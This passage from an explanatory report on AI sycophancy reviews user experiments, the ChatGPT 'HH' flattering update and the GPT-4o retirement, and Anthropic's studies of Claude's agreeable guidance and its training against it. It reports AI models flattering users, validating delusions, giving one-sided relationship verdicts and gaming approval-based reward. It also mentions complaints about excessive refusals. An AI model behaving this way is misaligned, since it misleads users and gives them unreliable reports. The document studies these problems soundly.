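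In a second study, 198 people wrote two emails, one about receiving the wrong headphones and one about noisy neighbours. They got at least two rounds of feedback from one of the four versions, which could comment on a draft but not rewrite it. Another AI model then graded the emails from 0 to 5, with no information about which version had helped.

Franker feedback did not produce noticeably better emails. After adjusting for the quality of people's first drafts, the final emails scored 0.03 points higher with the accuracy-first version than with the default, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.13 to 0.18. People revised more with the accuracy-first version, adding about 15 words, compared with 7 with the mildly sycophantic one. The emails may have been too easy to reveal a difference, since 64% of participants described their English as advanced. A frank critic would have more to contribute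 to a business plan with a fatal flaw. Participants in the writing study didn't rate the assistant, so the results can't show whether people resent criticism of their own work as much as disagreement about policy.

The accuracy-first version's manner may also have lowered its ratings in the policy discussions. It had instructions to be respectful, but also to be brief and skip unnecessary praise. Naveed and Fain acknowledge that they did not separate the effect of its manner from the effect of its disagreement.

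### Hearing the other side

Sun and Wang (2025) varied agreement and manner separately in *Be Friendly, Not Friends*. They had 224 people each discuss self-driving cars with one of four chatbots. Two adopted the participant's view and argued for it, while the other two kept presenting both sides. In each pair, one was warm and full of praise, and the other was formal and neutral.

People found the even-handed chatbots more irritating than the agreeable ones, averaging 2.75 versus 2.09 on a measure that combined anger with looking for flaws in the replies. The even-handed chatbots only kept mentioning the other side, without telling people they were wrong. If people had minded only a cold manner, praise should have reduced their irritation, but it did not do so significantly.

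However, the study was a weak test of manner because participants barely noticed the difference between the warm and neutral chatbots. On average, they rated the warm ones 4.97 out of 7 for being warm and complimentary, and the neutral ones 4.81. More noticeable praise might have reduced or increased their irritation.

Sun and Wang also asked whether people intended to keep using the chatbot. They estimate that agreement made people less irritated, which raised this intention by 0.15 points, and that warmth gave people a stronger sense of human contact, which raised it by 0.17 points. These estimates are rough because they depend on correlations between people's ratings. But they suggest, as the *Science* experiments weakly did, that making an assistant warmer could win back some of the goodwill a company loses when the assistant disagrees with users.

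Praise can make a chatbot seem less authentic when it also agrees with everything. Among the warm chatbots, people rated the even-handed one more authentic than the agreeable one (4.03 compared with 3.55 out of 7). Among the neutral chatbots, they rated the agreeable one more authentic (4.09 compared with 3.71). This reversal was statistically significant, but judging by the reported standard errors, neither gap would probably be significant by itself, so another experiment should confirm the reversal before anyone designs a product around it.

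The participants' comments make the pattern believable. One described the warm, agreeable chatbot as a "yes man" that people would not take seriously. Another, who had the neutral, agreeable chatbot, thought it had agreed because "I was making good points". Among people who began with a view for or against self-driving cars, 72.9% held it at least as strongly after talking to the neutral, agreeable chatbot, compared with 57.1% after talking to the neutral, even-handed one. Neutral agreement may therefore mislead people more than warm agreement, because they mistake it for an independent judgement.

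People can also lose trust in a chatbot that agrees with false statements. *Flattering to Deceive* (2024) describes an experiment with 100 people in which those who used such a chatbot trusted it less by the end, while trust rose in the comparison group. Candour may therefore drive away fewer users when they can check the facts, as the man with the dog-food plan can check his courier bill.

### Orders and suggestions

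Cox, Wester and van Berkel (2026) tested manner more clearly in *Polite But Boring?* by keeping the advice roughly the same and changing the wording. They asked 158 people to imagine having resolved to do something sensible, such as eating better after a diagnosis of high blood pressure, but being about to do the opposite. Participants told a chatbot what they intended to do, and it corrected them in one of three styles.

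The direct chatbot gave orders, such as "You should not eat a large pizza with extra cheese." The polite one made suggestions, often beginning with a phrase such as "I respect your choice, but have you considered". The third pretended to let its real opinion slip and then corrected itself, often saying "um" and "I mean". Each participant saw one style in two scenarios. The ratings below range from 1 to 7.

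| Reaction | Direct | Pretended slip | Polite |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anger | 2.45 | 2.39 | 1.73 |
| Feeling that the message threatened their freedom | 2.75 | 2.83 | 2.00 |
| Persuasiveness of the message | 2.62 | 3.00 | 3.44 |
| Said they would follow the advice | 11% | 22% | 33% |
| Said the advice had no effect on their plans | 52% | 40% | 27% |

People were three times as likely to say they would follow the advice when the chatbot was polite as when it gave orders. Psychologists call resistance to orders *reactance*, a reaction to feeling that someone is restricting one's freedom. One participant wanted to watch television "just to spite the algorithm, even though I knew it was correct". Even aids that don't criticise anyone may provoke a little reactance, which would fit the slightly lower ratings people gave to designs that made them wait or answer first.

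This is good evidence that manner matters, but the effect is probably smaller than measured. The direct chatbot was unusually bossy and gave no reasons. Some of the polite messages mentioned a benefit to health or the environment, which may account for part of the polite chatbot's advantage. The figures also describe what people said they would do in an imaginary situation. Finally, the researchers counted each person's two answers as if they came from different people, which makes the results look more certain than they are.

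The chatbot was also reminding people of a goal they had already accepted. The man who believes his dog-food plan is ready has not decided to reconsider it, so even a polite objection may annoy him more.

Politeness has drawbacks too. Several participants found the polite chatbot bland, and one expected to forget what it had said. Another thought it should have been more forceful about a bad decision. The pretended slips were more surprising and struck some people as funny, but they made people as angry as the orders did.

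The most important factor may be whether people feel that the decision is still theirs. Cox and colleagues describe earlier work by Carpenter and Pascual in which a direct request, followed by a reminder that the person was free to refuse, felt less threatening and got more compliance than a polite request. An assistant could therefore be blunt about the facts as long as it doesn't tell the user what to do.

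### When a friendly tone helps wrong advice

If a better manner makes people more receptive to good advice, it may do the same for bad advice. Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026) tested this in *The Decision to Verify* with 199 people and six difficult multiple-choice questions, such as which South American country has the highest plant biodiversity after Brazil. A chatbot offered an answer to each question and was right half the time.

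For some participants, the researchers had a model rewrite the chatbot's neutral answers in a warm style without changing their content. Each rewritten answer began with "Amazing question!", used emojis and ended with an offer to explore the subject further. All participants could search the web or ask another AI, and a browser extension recorded the pages they opened.

When the chatbot was wrong, warmth roughly doubled the odds that people would choose its answer, so a 50% chance would rise to about 67%. Yazan and colleagues conclude that warmth increases overreliance. But the estimated effect was almost as large when the chatbot was right, though it narrowly missed statistical significance. Warmth probably made people more likely to agree with the chatbot whether it was right or wrong.

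Warmth, like candour, could therefore help an assistant correct more of its users' mistakes but also talk them out of more right answers. This is an inference, because participants saw the chatbot's answer before giving their own, so it never contradicted an answer they had already given.

Warmth did not significantly change how often people got the right answer. Each question had three wrong options, so people who rejected the chatbot's mistake could still choose another wrong answer. Warmth also did not significantly change whether people checked. Checking seems to have been mostly habit, since 82 people consulted ordinary websites for all six questions and 63 for none. A less effusive tone would probably not get those 63 people to check.

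In the *Science* experiments, by contrast, a warmer tone did not make people more likely to accept a verdict about a personal conflict. People may rely more on tone when they have little idea of the answer than when they can judge a quarrel for themselves. Yazan and colleagues' warm replies were also unusually gushing.

### One objection in three wordings

An assistant could tell the man about his courier problem in any of these ways:

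| Manner | Wording |
|---|---|
| Commanding | "You should not launch this plan. You will lose $3 on every box. You should find a cheaper courier." |
| Considerate | "I can see why you want to get started, and it's your decision. But you will lose $3 on every box, so I don't think the plan is ready. A cheaper courier could fix that." |
| Effusive | "What an amazing idea! You will lose $3 on every box, so I don't think the plan is ready, but I'd be so happy to help you find a cheaper courier!" |

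All three say the plan isn't ready and give the same reason. In Cox and colleagues' experiment, orders made people angrier and less willing to follow advice, which is fairly strong evidence for the considerate wording over the commanding one. A real user with savings at stake might react differently, but there is little reason to think he would prefer orders.

The case for the considerate wording over the effusive one is much weaker, because none of these experiments compared the two. Sun and Wang's results give no reason to expect praise to make the objection less irritating. Yazan and colleagues' results suggest the effusive version might persuade more people whether or not the assistant was right, which would be riskier if the objection were a guess about demand instead of simple arithmetic.

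Considerate wording probably won't make a candid assistant as popular as an agreeable one. Chatbots irritated people just by repeatedly presenting both sides, and praise did not clearly help. But some of the gap that Naveed and Fain found may exist because their accuracy-first version was brief and lacked praise. A developer could change both without making the model give in to users more often.

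A developer who softens an objection also has to make sure the assistant still states it. "Have you thought about your courier costs?" is gentler than any of the three wordings, and it resembles the polite messages that worked best for Cox and colleagues. But it leaves out both the $3 loss and the assistant's view that the plan isn't ready. The man could truthfully answer yes and launch the next day. An objection can be softened without being dropped, since Isley and colleagues' more receptive rewrites almost always kept the original verdict.

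## ChatGPT's agreeable update, its withdrawal and the retirement of GPT-4o

Unlike the people in these experiments, ChatGPT's users could take their questions to a rival. Between April 2025 and February 2026, OpenAI gave them a markedly more flattering assistant, then a cooler one, and then removed an older model that some of them had grown attached to. These changes are the nearest thing to a public field test of candour, but its effect is hard to isolate because OpenAI changed the assistant for nearly everyone at once and changed much more than its agreeableness.

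### The version that won the test

The April 2025 update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, combined several changes, including better memory, fresher data and an extra reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. According to OpenAI, each change looked beneficial on its own. Together they seem to have weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

*What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, a New York Times investigation (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), describes how the company chose the update. Engineers built many candidate versions and A/B tested the handful that scored highest for intelligence and safety. Four employees told the reporters that users preferred the replies of one version, known internally as HH, and were more likely to come back to it daily.

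The team responsible for ChatGPT's tone also tried HH and thought it pushed too hard to keep conversations going and gave too much praise. OpenAI had no pre-release evaluation for sycophancy, so the testers had only their impressions to weigh against favourable numbers, and the company released HH.

The HH result is stronger evidence than a stated wish to return, because OpenAI observed what users did. But it does not isolate the effect of agreeableness, because the candidates also differed in how engineers had trained them for science, coding and intuition. People may have come back to HH partly because it was more useful. The published accounts do not include the size of the difference in return rates, the length of the test, or whether users who skipped a day had gone to a rival.

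### Five days in public

OpenAI finished rolling out the HH update on Friday 25 April, and users complained right away that ChatGPT was calling them geniuses. One jokingly asked whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, and ChatGPT replied that the idea had potential. Late on Sunday, OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the flattery. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

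The favourable test and the angry reaction are compatible, because a return rate describes the average user and public complaints come from the most vocal. ChatGPT had about 500 million weekly users at the time. Suppose HH brought back one extra user in 100 and prompted one in 1,000 to complain. It would have gained 5 million returning users and 500,000 angry ones, and the anger would have been much easier to see. (Only the 500 million is a real figure.)

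OpenAI's first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, attributes the mistake to focusing too much on short-term feedback and too little on how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time. The complaints began almost immediately, so users gradually tiring of flattery can't explain most of them, though people may well tire of it. The backlash was enough to make OpenAI withdraw a version that had done well on the company's own measure of retention. But the complaints don't show that anyone stopped using ChatGPT, and OpenAI's accounts include no usage figures for those days.

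Users still did not have a candid assistant after OpenAI withdrew HH. The company went back to GG, a version from late March, to keep its gains in mathematics, science and coding. GG was one of the last couple of updates, which Sam Altman, the chief executive, had publicly described as too sycophantic. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that ChatGPT went on flattering some people through the spring and summer. They found nearly 50 cases in which people had mental health crises during conversations with it. These cases do not establish how common such crises were, or that flattery caused them. But the return rate would have counted a user who came back every day to discuss a delusion the same as one who came back every day for help with homework.

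### GPT-5 and the return of GPT-4o

In August 2025, OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5, which Hill and Valentino-DeVries describe as less validating and more likely to push back against delusional thinking. Some users found it cold and said they felt they had lost a friend. BGR's *How To Use GPT-4o In ChatGPT If You Hate The GPT-5 Upgrade* quotes an 8 August post in which Altman admitted that OpenAI had underestimated how much people valued some things about GPT-4o, even if GPT-5 performed better in most ways.

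OpenAI first let subscribers to its $20-a-month Plus plan turn GPT-4o back on in their settings. The following week it made the model available by default to all paying users, as VentureBeat reported. Free users did not get it back. Altman also promised to make GPT-5 feel warmer, but less annoying to most users than GPT-4o had been, according to BGR's *ChatGPT Plus Users Get Access To More Legacy Models*.

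The protest shows that some people cared a great deal about GPT-4o, but it is hard to tell how much of the protest was about disagreement. OpenAI (2026) later said that some subscribers had preferred GPT-4o's conversational style and warmth, while others needed more time to move work such as creative brainstorming to a new model. An assistant can be warm without agreeing, and people often object when a company suddenly replaces a tool they have built habits around. The protesters were also asking OpenAI to let them keep using ChatGPT in the way they liked. OpenAI restored GPT-4o for paying users within days, so we can't tell how many would have left if it had refused.

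### "Code Orange"

In October, Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, declared a "Code Orange" in a message to all employees. According to four employees who spoke to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, he wrote that the company faced the greatest competitive pressure it had ever seen and that the new, safer version of the chatbot wasn't connecting with users. The message linked to a memo that set a goal of increasing daily active users by 5% by the end of the year.

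This is evidence that the people running ChatGPT, who could see usage data that outsiders can't, thought the less validating model was hurting them. But a company may also set a growth target when use is rising too slowly, so the target doesn't show that users were leaving. October 2025 was ChatGPT's busiest month on the web between July 2025 and October 2026, according to *Top AI Chatbots by Market Share November 2026* (2026), a compilation of web traffic estimates from Similarweb by the marketing agency Momentic.

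ChatGPT's sessions grew rapidly until mid-2025, then stayed largely flat from July 2025 to June 2026, according to an estimate of combined web and app use reported in EconoTimes' *Graphite Estimates ChatGPT Holds More Than 81% of Sessions* (2026). Because the plateau began about a month before GPT-5 arrived, GPT-5's manner is unlikely to have started it, though it could have prolonged it.

### What 0.1% of users means

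On 29 January 2026, OpenAI announced that it would retire GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February, because only 0.1% of users still chose it each day. Most users could not have chosen it, so the figure is weak evidence that almost nobody wanted the old model after trying the newer ones. Free users had lost access the previous August, and people with workplace accounts could select it only if an administrator had turned on older models, according to an OpenAI help page.

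OpenAI did not say whether the 0.1% referred to all users or only to those with access to GPT-4o, and the difference is large. Charles River Associates' *Three Bets on AIs Future* (2026) puts ChatGPT's daily users at more than 390 million in December 2025. If 0.1% of all users chose GPT-4o, that was about 390,000 people a day. If one user in 20 had access, which is an invented figure, those 390,000 were 2% of the people who could have chosen the model. Under the same assumption, if the 0.1% referred only to users with access, about 20,000 people a day chose it.

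Even 2% is a small minority, but the figure is a poor measure of how many people want an agreeable assistant. It leaves out anyone who used GPT-4o only once or twice a week and anyone who had already left. OpenAI had also spent several months making its newer models warmer, so some people who missed GPT-4o may have found GPT-5.2 close enough.

Those who still used GPT-4o objected loudly. TechRadar's *‘Time to cancel’* quotes a paying subscriber who said it was time to cancel and another user who proposed a new round of petitions, but it does not count cancellations. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reported in *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions* that others tried to build their own substitutes. OpenAI continued to sell developers access to GPT-4o, so a user could replace ChatGPT with a home-made version and remain an OpenAI customer. Business and education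 customers could keep using GPT-4o in their own customised chatbots until 3 April, according to OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*.

### Adjusting the tone

OpenAI had promised a choice of default personalities when it withdrew HH, and it presented its style settings and warmth controls as part of the answer to these complaints. It also kept changing the default itself. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* list these changes to its Instant models, which handle everyday conversation:

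| Date in 2026 | Model | Change |
|---|---|---|
| 22 January | GPT-5.2 Instant | More conversational, and better at adapting its tone to the context |
| 10 February | GPT-5.2 Instant | More measured and grounded |
| 3 March | GPT-5.3 Instant | Fewer dead ends, caveats and overly declarative phrases |
| 16 March | GPT-5.3 Instant | Fewer teasers, such as "You'll never believe…" |
| 28 May | GPT-5.5 Instant | More natural in everyday conversation, with fewer overlong replies |

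OpenAI's January change moved the assistant back toward GPT-4o by making it chattier, but the February change, three days before GPT-4o's retirement, made it more restrained. Removing teasers probably made users a little less likely to continue a conversation, which a company interested only in engagement would not want.

These notes contain no information on whether the assistant contradicts users more or less often. A model that uses fewer caveats might state objections more clearly, or leave them out. The notes also have no data on how any change affected return rates, so outsiders cannot use them to find out how much candour users will tolerate.

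### Did ChatGPT lose its users?

Momentic's figures cover web visits to seven large assistants. The table gives the shares of the three largest.

| Month | ChatGPT | Gemini | Claude | What OpenAI had recently done |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | 79.0% | 7.6% | 1.4% | Withdrawn HH |
| October 2025 | 73.1% | 14.0% | 2.3% | Replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 |
| January 2026 | 64.5% | 23.3% | 2.3% | Added controls for warmth |
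| April 2026 | 54.7% | 27.4% | 8.2% | Retired GPT-4o |
| July 2026 | 55.3% | 27.3% | 9.8% | Revised GPT-5.5 Instant's style |
| October 2026 | 56.6% | 24.7% | 11.7% | – |

ChatGPT's share of visits fell after the cooler GPT-5 arrived in August 2025, but nearly all of the decline came from its rivals' growth. Its share held at 78% to 79% through that month, then fell by about 24.5 percentage points over the next nine months. Visits to ChatGPT barely fell, from 6.17 billion in October 2025 to 6.05 billion a year later, while visits to all seven assistants grew from 8.43 billion to 10.68 billion. If ChatGPT had kept the missing 0.12 billion visits, its share in October 2026 would have been 57.1% instead of 56.6%.

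Total visits can hold steady even if users switch to rivals, because new users may replace those who leave. A cooler manner might also have put off new users rather than existing ones. These totals don't follow individual people, so they cannot rule out either possibility. ChatGPT would have needed about 7.8 billion visits to keep its October 2025 share a year later. But its share did not closely follow the assistant's tone. It kept falling through the spring of 2026, after OpenAI had made its models warmer, and then partly recovered over the summer as Gemini and several smaller rivals shrank.

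The size of the decline also depends on what is counted. In June, Hale (2026) reported in *ChatGPT market share falls below 50% for first time* that ChatGPT still had more than a billion monthly users. In Momentic's figures, ChatGPT's share never fell below 53.7%. The estimate EconoTimes reports, which includes mobile apps, gives ChatGPT more than 81% of sessions across six assistants in September 2026, with no rival reaching 10%. Momentic's figures also leave out companion apps such as Character.AI, where someone who missed GPT-4o's warmth might well have gone.

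Rivals had other ways to attract users. Muppidi reports in *ChatGPT Nears 900 Million Weekly Active Users But Gemini is Catching Up* that Gemini's share of app downloads rose in late November 2025, after Google released Gemini 3. Gemini's web visits had doubled since August, while ChatGPT's had risen by about 1%. Google also builds Gemini into Android phones and its office software, so many people come across it without looking for a new assistant. Price matters too. In Awan and colleagues' late-2025 survey, a fifth of 69 paying ChatGPT users said they would switch to a competitor if the price rose by 25%.

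The complaints recorded in the same survey give some idea of how much agreeableness mattered to users. When asked what frustrated them most about AI models, 38 of 170 people mentioned made-up facts, 26 excessive filtering or refusals, and five sycophancy. Coldness and too much criticism were not among the ten most common complaints, although the survey took place a few months after the GPT-5 protest. The technology enthusiasts who dominated the sample also probably use assistants less for emotional support than other people do.

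Of the 21 people who had switched to Gemini as their main assistant, 18 had come from ChatGPT, as had 11 of the 14 who had switched to Claude. These figures are weaker evidence against ChatGPT than they seem, because most people start with ChatGPT, so their first switch has to be away from it.

Preferences have also shifted in the wider population. EMARKETER's *Consumers’ preference for AI tools diversifies, shrinking ChatGPT’s lead* describes YouGov surveys of American adults who had recently used generative AI. Between February and July 2026, the share who preferred ChatGPT fell by 5.9 points to 33.7%, while Gemini's rose by 6.8 points to 18.2%. The shift began around the time of GPT-4o's retirement, but people who prefer Gemini may still use ChatGPT, and another event in late February also gave people a reason to reconsider.

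### What a visible exodus looks like

On 28 February 2026, two weeks after GPT-4o's retirement, OpenAI announced a deal with the US Department of War. Anthropic had refused to let the department use Claude for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. Lee (2026), in *ChatGPT Uninstalls Surge Amidst Deal With US Department of War*, measured the reaction with data from the app-tracking company Sensor Tower. American uninstalls of ChatGPT rose by 295% in a day. Claude's American downloads rose by 51% on the same day, and on 2 March they overtook ChatGPT's for the first time.

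In the clearest case of people leaving ChatGPT, they gave political and ethical reasons, according to Built In's *Why Are Millions of Users Leaving ChatGPT for Claude?*. A few may also have had GPT-4o in mind. Tom's Guide's *700,000 users are ditching ChatGPT*, an article about the QuitGPT boycott campaign, also discusses complaints about the product, but those it lists are verbosity, disclaimers and *too much* sycophancy.

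Lee finds that uninstalls tripled during the political reaction, comparing 28 February to 3 March with the average for the previous 30 days. Those 30 days include both the announcement of GPT-4o's retirement and the retirement itself, so neither can have caused a sustained rise on a similar scale. Either could still have caused a brief rise, since doubling uninstalls for three days, for example, would have raised the 30-day average by only 10%.

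Even the political exodus had a limited effect on ChatGPT use. Its daily American users were down by only 2% on the previous week, and by October its American web visits were 14% higher than a year earlier, on Momentic's figures. Claude's gain was larger and lasted longer. Its worldwide visits rose from 290 million in February to 614 million in March and never fell back. Many newcomers probably kept both assistants, since Apptopia found that people who downloaded Claude spent less time in ChatGPT but did not necessarily abandon it.

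Rijo (2026), in *Claude gains 540% in visits with 0.46% from paid traffic, Similarweb finds*, reports that the share of new users still using Claude's website after six months rose from 25% to 45%. Claude also became much more capable over the same period, and the figure does not separate the effect of those improvements from any effect of candour.

### The users who wanted less flattery

Some ChatGPT users left an agreeable assistant for a more candid one, the reverse of the switch that has been the worry so far. Noshin, Ahmed and Sultana (2026), in *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI*, collected 3,600 posts and about 140,000 comments written between July and December 2025 on the Reddit forum r/ChatGPT. They read a selection closely and used word lists to estimate how common each theme was in the whole collection.

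Many people kept using ChatGPT and tried to work around its flattery. About 8% of the discussion concerned custom instructions or prompts for reducing it. Some users told ChatGPT to challenge faulty reasoning. Others learned to hide what they hoped to hear. One recommended asking about the benefits and drawbacks of bananas in general, because ChatGPT would confirm a suspected allergy if the user mentioned it. Others skipped the compliments, or stopped asking for personal advice and used ChatGPT only for practical tasks.

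A few users did switch. Noshin and colleagues attribute three comments to the same person, who was using ChatGPT to plan a startup. In one, the user had tested ChatGPT with deliberately weak business ideas, and it endorsed them all. In another, the user reported that custom instructions had made it push back. In the third, the user had moved to Grok, a rival from Elon Musk's xAI, and was pleased that it had called an offensive joke rude. Noshin and colleagues do not report the order of these events, but a workaround may not be enough to keep a user who no longer trusts ChatGPT's default behavior.

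Others on the forum valued the same behaviour. Positive sentiment toward sycophancy and related behaviour appeared in about 10% of the discussion and negative sentiment in about 9.5%. People who praised it often described trauma, isolation or poor mental health, and some credited ChatGPT's validation with helping them through a crisis. Other users thought these same people were the most likely to become dependent on it. The percentages are rough, because the search terms included general words such as "attitude", "letter" and "press", and the researchers used a word list to classify sentiment across the whole collection.

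The users disagreed about which model flattered people more. One blamed GPT-4o for persuading people that they were geniuses, while another, who had health anxiety, complained that GPT-5 agreed with everything and made the anxiety worse. GPT-5 may have been less warm than GPT-4o without being much more willing to tell people they were wrong. If so, the protest in August was mainly a reaction to the change in manner, and ChatGPT's users have yet to try a default as candid as the challenging chatbots in the experiments.

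The study cannot show how many people left ChatGPT because of its flattery. It counted comments on a ChatGPT forum rather than tracking users between products, and people who had left for good had little reason to keep posting there.

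## What users' ratings of Claude show, and how Anthropic trained it to agree less

Reddit comments come from a vocal minority, but AI companies also have users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of replies. Such ratings were part of the training reward that led GPT-4o to flatter users. Anthropic has published studies of which replies users and paid raters prefer, and has described how it trained Claude to give in to users less often.

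### What human raters reward

In 2023, Sharma and colleagues, most of them at Anthropic, looked for a source of sycophancy in 15,000 pairs of replies. Crowd workers had picked the more helpful reply in each pair, and Anthropic used choices from the same dataset to help train Claude 2. GPT-4 compared the replies on 23 features, such as truthfulness, empathy and whether they matched the user's beliefs. The researchers then estimated how much each feature helped a reply to win:

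$$P(\text{A beats B}) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-\sum_i \alpha_i \phi_i}}$$

Here $\phi_i$ is 1 if reply A has more of feature $i$ than reply B, −1 if it has less and 0 if they are equal, while $\alpha_i$ is the weight raters seem to give the feature. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the features that best predicted which reply raters preferred. But no feature changed a reply's chance of being preferred by more than about 6%, and raters rewarded truthfulness too.

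The researchers also tested Claude 2's preference model on 266 misconceptions. It scored a persuasive reply that agreed with the user above a bare correction 95% of the time. A correction that explained the mistake usually scored higher than the agreeable reply, but on the hardest misconceptions it scored lower 45% of the time. That is a reason to show the man with the dog-food plan his arithmetic instead of just telling him he is wrong. But the researchers made the test deliberately severe by picking each agreeable reply as the best of 4,096 attempts.

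Crowd workers also tended to prefer the correction that came with an explanation, but less reliably as the misconceptions got harder. They did not hold these misconceptions themselves and could not look anything up, so their mistakes show that a well-written falsehood can fool a rater, which is a different problem from raters enjoying agreement.

Later work has weakened the idea that raters simply like agreement. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) examined the same Anthropic dataset and two others, this time checking whether the user's claim deserved agreement. The table shows, in percentage points, how much more often raters preferred the more agreeable reply than the less agreeable one.

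| Dataset and raters | All claims | Valid factual claims | Invalid moral or interpersonal claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic: crowd workers imagining they had written the request | +10.6 | +14.5 | +3.4 |
| Chatbot Arena: users of a public site for comparing models | +8.6 | +14.2 | +23.4 |
| Community Alignment: paid raters in five countries | +1.5 | +4.1 | −2.3 |

In the Anthropic data, raters favoured agreement much more when the user had a fact right than when the user's moral claim was wrong. Some of the apparent preference for flattery in 2023 was therefore probably a preference for correct answers. The Chatbot Arena result is less reassuring, because its raters were real users and they favoured agreement most on the invalid moral claims. This is only one part of the data, but it is closer than the other two datasets to what happens when someone asks an assistant about a quarrel and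 then rates the reply.

### Conversations that users liked and some regretted

In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) used Claude models to classify 1.5 million consumer conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025 for *disempowerment potential*. A conversation has this potential if it could lead the user to form false beliefs, make value judgements that are not really their own, or act against their values. The researchers measured potential because they could rarely tell from a transcript what someone truly values or does next.

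Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, in which Claude confirmed a delusion or supplied made-up information, occurred in about 1 in 1,300 conversations (0.076%). Severe distortion of values and of actions was rarer, though each occurred in more than 1 in 10,000. The risk depended heavily on the subject. About 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle had at least moderate potential for some kind of distortion, compared with under 1% of those on software development.

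When Claude risked distorting a user's beliefs, it was usually by validating what they already thought, and rarely by inventing facts. Users often asked for this validation and then built on it.

To find out whether users minded, the researchers examined 563,612 conversations that users had rated between October 2024 and November 2025. Of these ratings, 79.8% were thumbs-up. The share was higher in conversations with a moderate or severe potential risk to users' beliefs, values or actions, and this held for each of the three.

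These ratings are weaker evidence that users like flattery than they seem, because disempowerment potential also covers giving orders. In one invented example, an overwhelmed user who hasn't eaten asks the assistant to "just decide for me". One reply tells the user to stop work and eat, while the other suggests this but asks what sounds doable. The researchers count only the first as disempowering, though it seems to do little harm, and an Anthropic preference model scored it 0.98 points higher. If the model's scores work in the usual way, people should prefer that reply about 73% of the time. Some of the high ratings may therefore come from users who like clear instructions, which a candid assistant could also give.

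In the rated sample, conversations where users appeared to have acted against their own values got far fewer thumbs-up than average. The classifiers found signs of such actions in 0.018% of the December conversations. Some users had sent a romantic interest or relative a message that Claude had drafted, then came back and wrote things like "it wasn't me" or "I should have listened to my own intuition".

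The study does not quite show that people like disempowering advice until they act on it. The classifiers used regret as one sign that a user had acted on such advice, so low ratings in these cases were almost inevitable. Someone who sent a message Claude wrote and was delighted with the result would probably not have counted. The researchers also compared different conversations and did not track whether users who clicked thumbs-up later changed their minds.

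Users who adopted false beliefs kept giving above-average ratings. This is more worrying for a company that relies on ratings, because users can't report mistakes they haven't noticed.

### Who clicks

Thumbs data can also distort comparisons, because most users probably never click, and those who do tend to have had an unusually good or bad experience.

Suppose, with invented figures, that 70% of users are satisfied with ordinary conversations and 70% with emotional ones. If 2% of satisfied users and 1% of dissatisfied users rate an ordinary conversation, 82% of the ratings are thumbs-up. If 3% of satisfied users and still 1% of dissatisfied users rate an emotional conversation, about 88% are thumbs-up, although users are no more satisfied.

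Sharma, McCain and colleagues found similar patterns across subjects, so a tendency to rate personal conversations generously can't explain the whole result. But people may still be more likely to leave a rating when Claude has just told them they're right than when they're equally satisfied with a balanced answer. The data also can't show how the same person would have rated a franker reply.

Anthropic does not have to pass this bias on to its models. The researchers tested a recent preference model on 360 prompts designed to invite disempowering answers. Anthropic had trained the model to favour helpful, honest and harmless replies. Picking the replies it scored highest did not much change the share of disempowering answers. The preference model did not strongly reward such answers, as users' raw thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings might have, but it did not discourage them either.

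### Where Claude gave way

Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) measured sycophancy more directly. The company sampled 1 million conversations from March and April 2026 and kept about 639,000 after filtering for unique users. In about 38,000 of these, or 6%, people asked what they should do in their own lives. Claude Sonnet 4.5 judged whether Claude was willing to push back, held its position when challenged, kept its praise in proportion and spoke frankly.

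By this measure, Claude was sycophantic in 9% of guidance conversations. The rate was 25% for relationships and 38% for spirituality. In some relationship conversations, Claude said the other person was in the wrong after hearing only the user's account. In others, it helped users read romantic interest into ordinary friendliness. Anthropic focused on relationships because they came up much more often than spirituality. They were the subject of 12% of guidance conversations, which implies that they accounted for about a third of the sycophantic ones.

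Users pushed back against Claude in 21% of relationship conversations, compared with an average of 15% in other areas. Claude was sycophantic in 18% of conversations with pushback and 9% of those without. Anthropic suggests that pushback makes it harder for Claude to stay neutral when it has heard only one side.

Pushback alone probably explains little of the problem with relationship advice. The figures imply that Claude was sycophantic in about 7% of guidance conversations on other subjects, 18 percentage points below the rate for relationships. If users push back in six more of every 100 relationship conversations, and Claude is 9 points more likely to be sycophantic in each of those, the overall rate would rise by only about half a point. Unless pushback affects Claude far more in relationship conversations, most of the gap must have another cause, such as Claude hearing only one side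 of the story.

The study measured what Claude wrote, so it cannot show how many users accepted bad advice. Some would have heard other views, since 22% of people mentioned having sought support from other sources, such as friends, family or professionals.

### Training Claude to hold its position

Anthropic used these findings in training Claude Opus 4.7, which it released in April 2026, and another model, Mythos Preview. It made the training data as follows:

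1. Anthropic identified how users pushed back in conversations where Claude became sycophantic. Some criticised its first assessment, and others supplied a flood of one-sided detail.
2. It wrote these patterns into artificial scenarios in which a user asks for relationship advice.
3. The model in training produced two replies to each scenario.
4. A separate copy of Claude graded how well the replies followed Claude's constitution, a document that sets out how Anthropic wants Claude to behave.

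Anthropic does not describe the next step, but this kind of training normally makes the higher-graded reply more likely. Users' approval is not part of the grade, so a frank reply can get the higher grade even if a real user would have given it a thumbs-down.

Much then depends on which values the grader emphasises. Bhattacharjee and colleagues trained a small Llama model with AI graders that emphasised values such as supportiveness and empathy. The model agreed inappropriately 2.95 percentage points more often than when the graders played those values down. The researchers had picked values likely to cause this, but the result shows that a company can replace users with AI graders and still reward agreement.

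To measure the improvement, Anthropic collected guidance conversations that users had shared through the feedback button and in which older models had been sycophantic. It gave each new model part of a conversation, presented the earlier replies as the model's own, and graded what the model wrote next. This test is hard because Claude tends to stay consistent within a conversation, and here it has to depart from the earlier sycophantic replies. On relationship advice, Opus 4.7 was sycophantic half as often as its predecessor, Opus 4.6.

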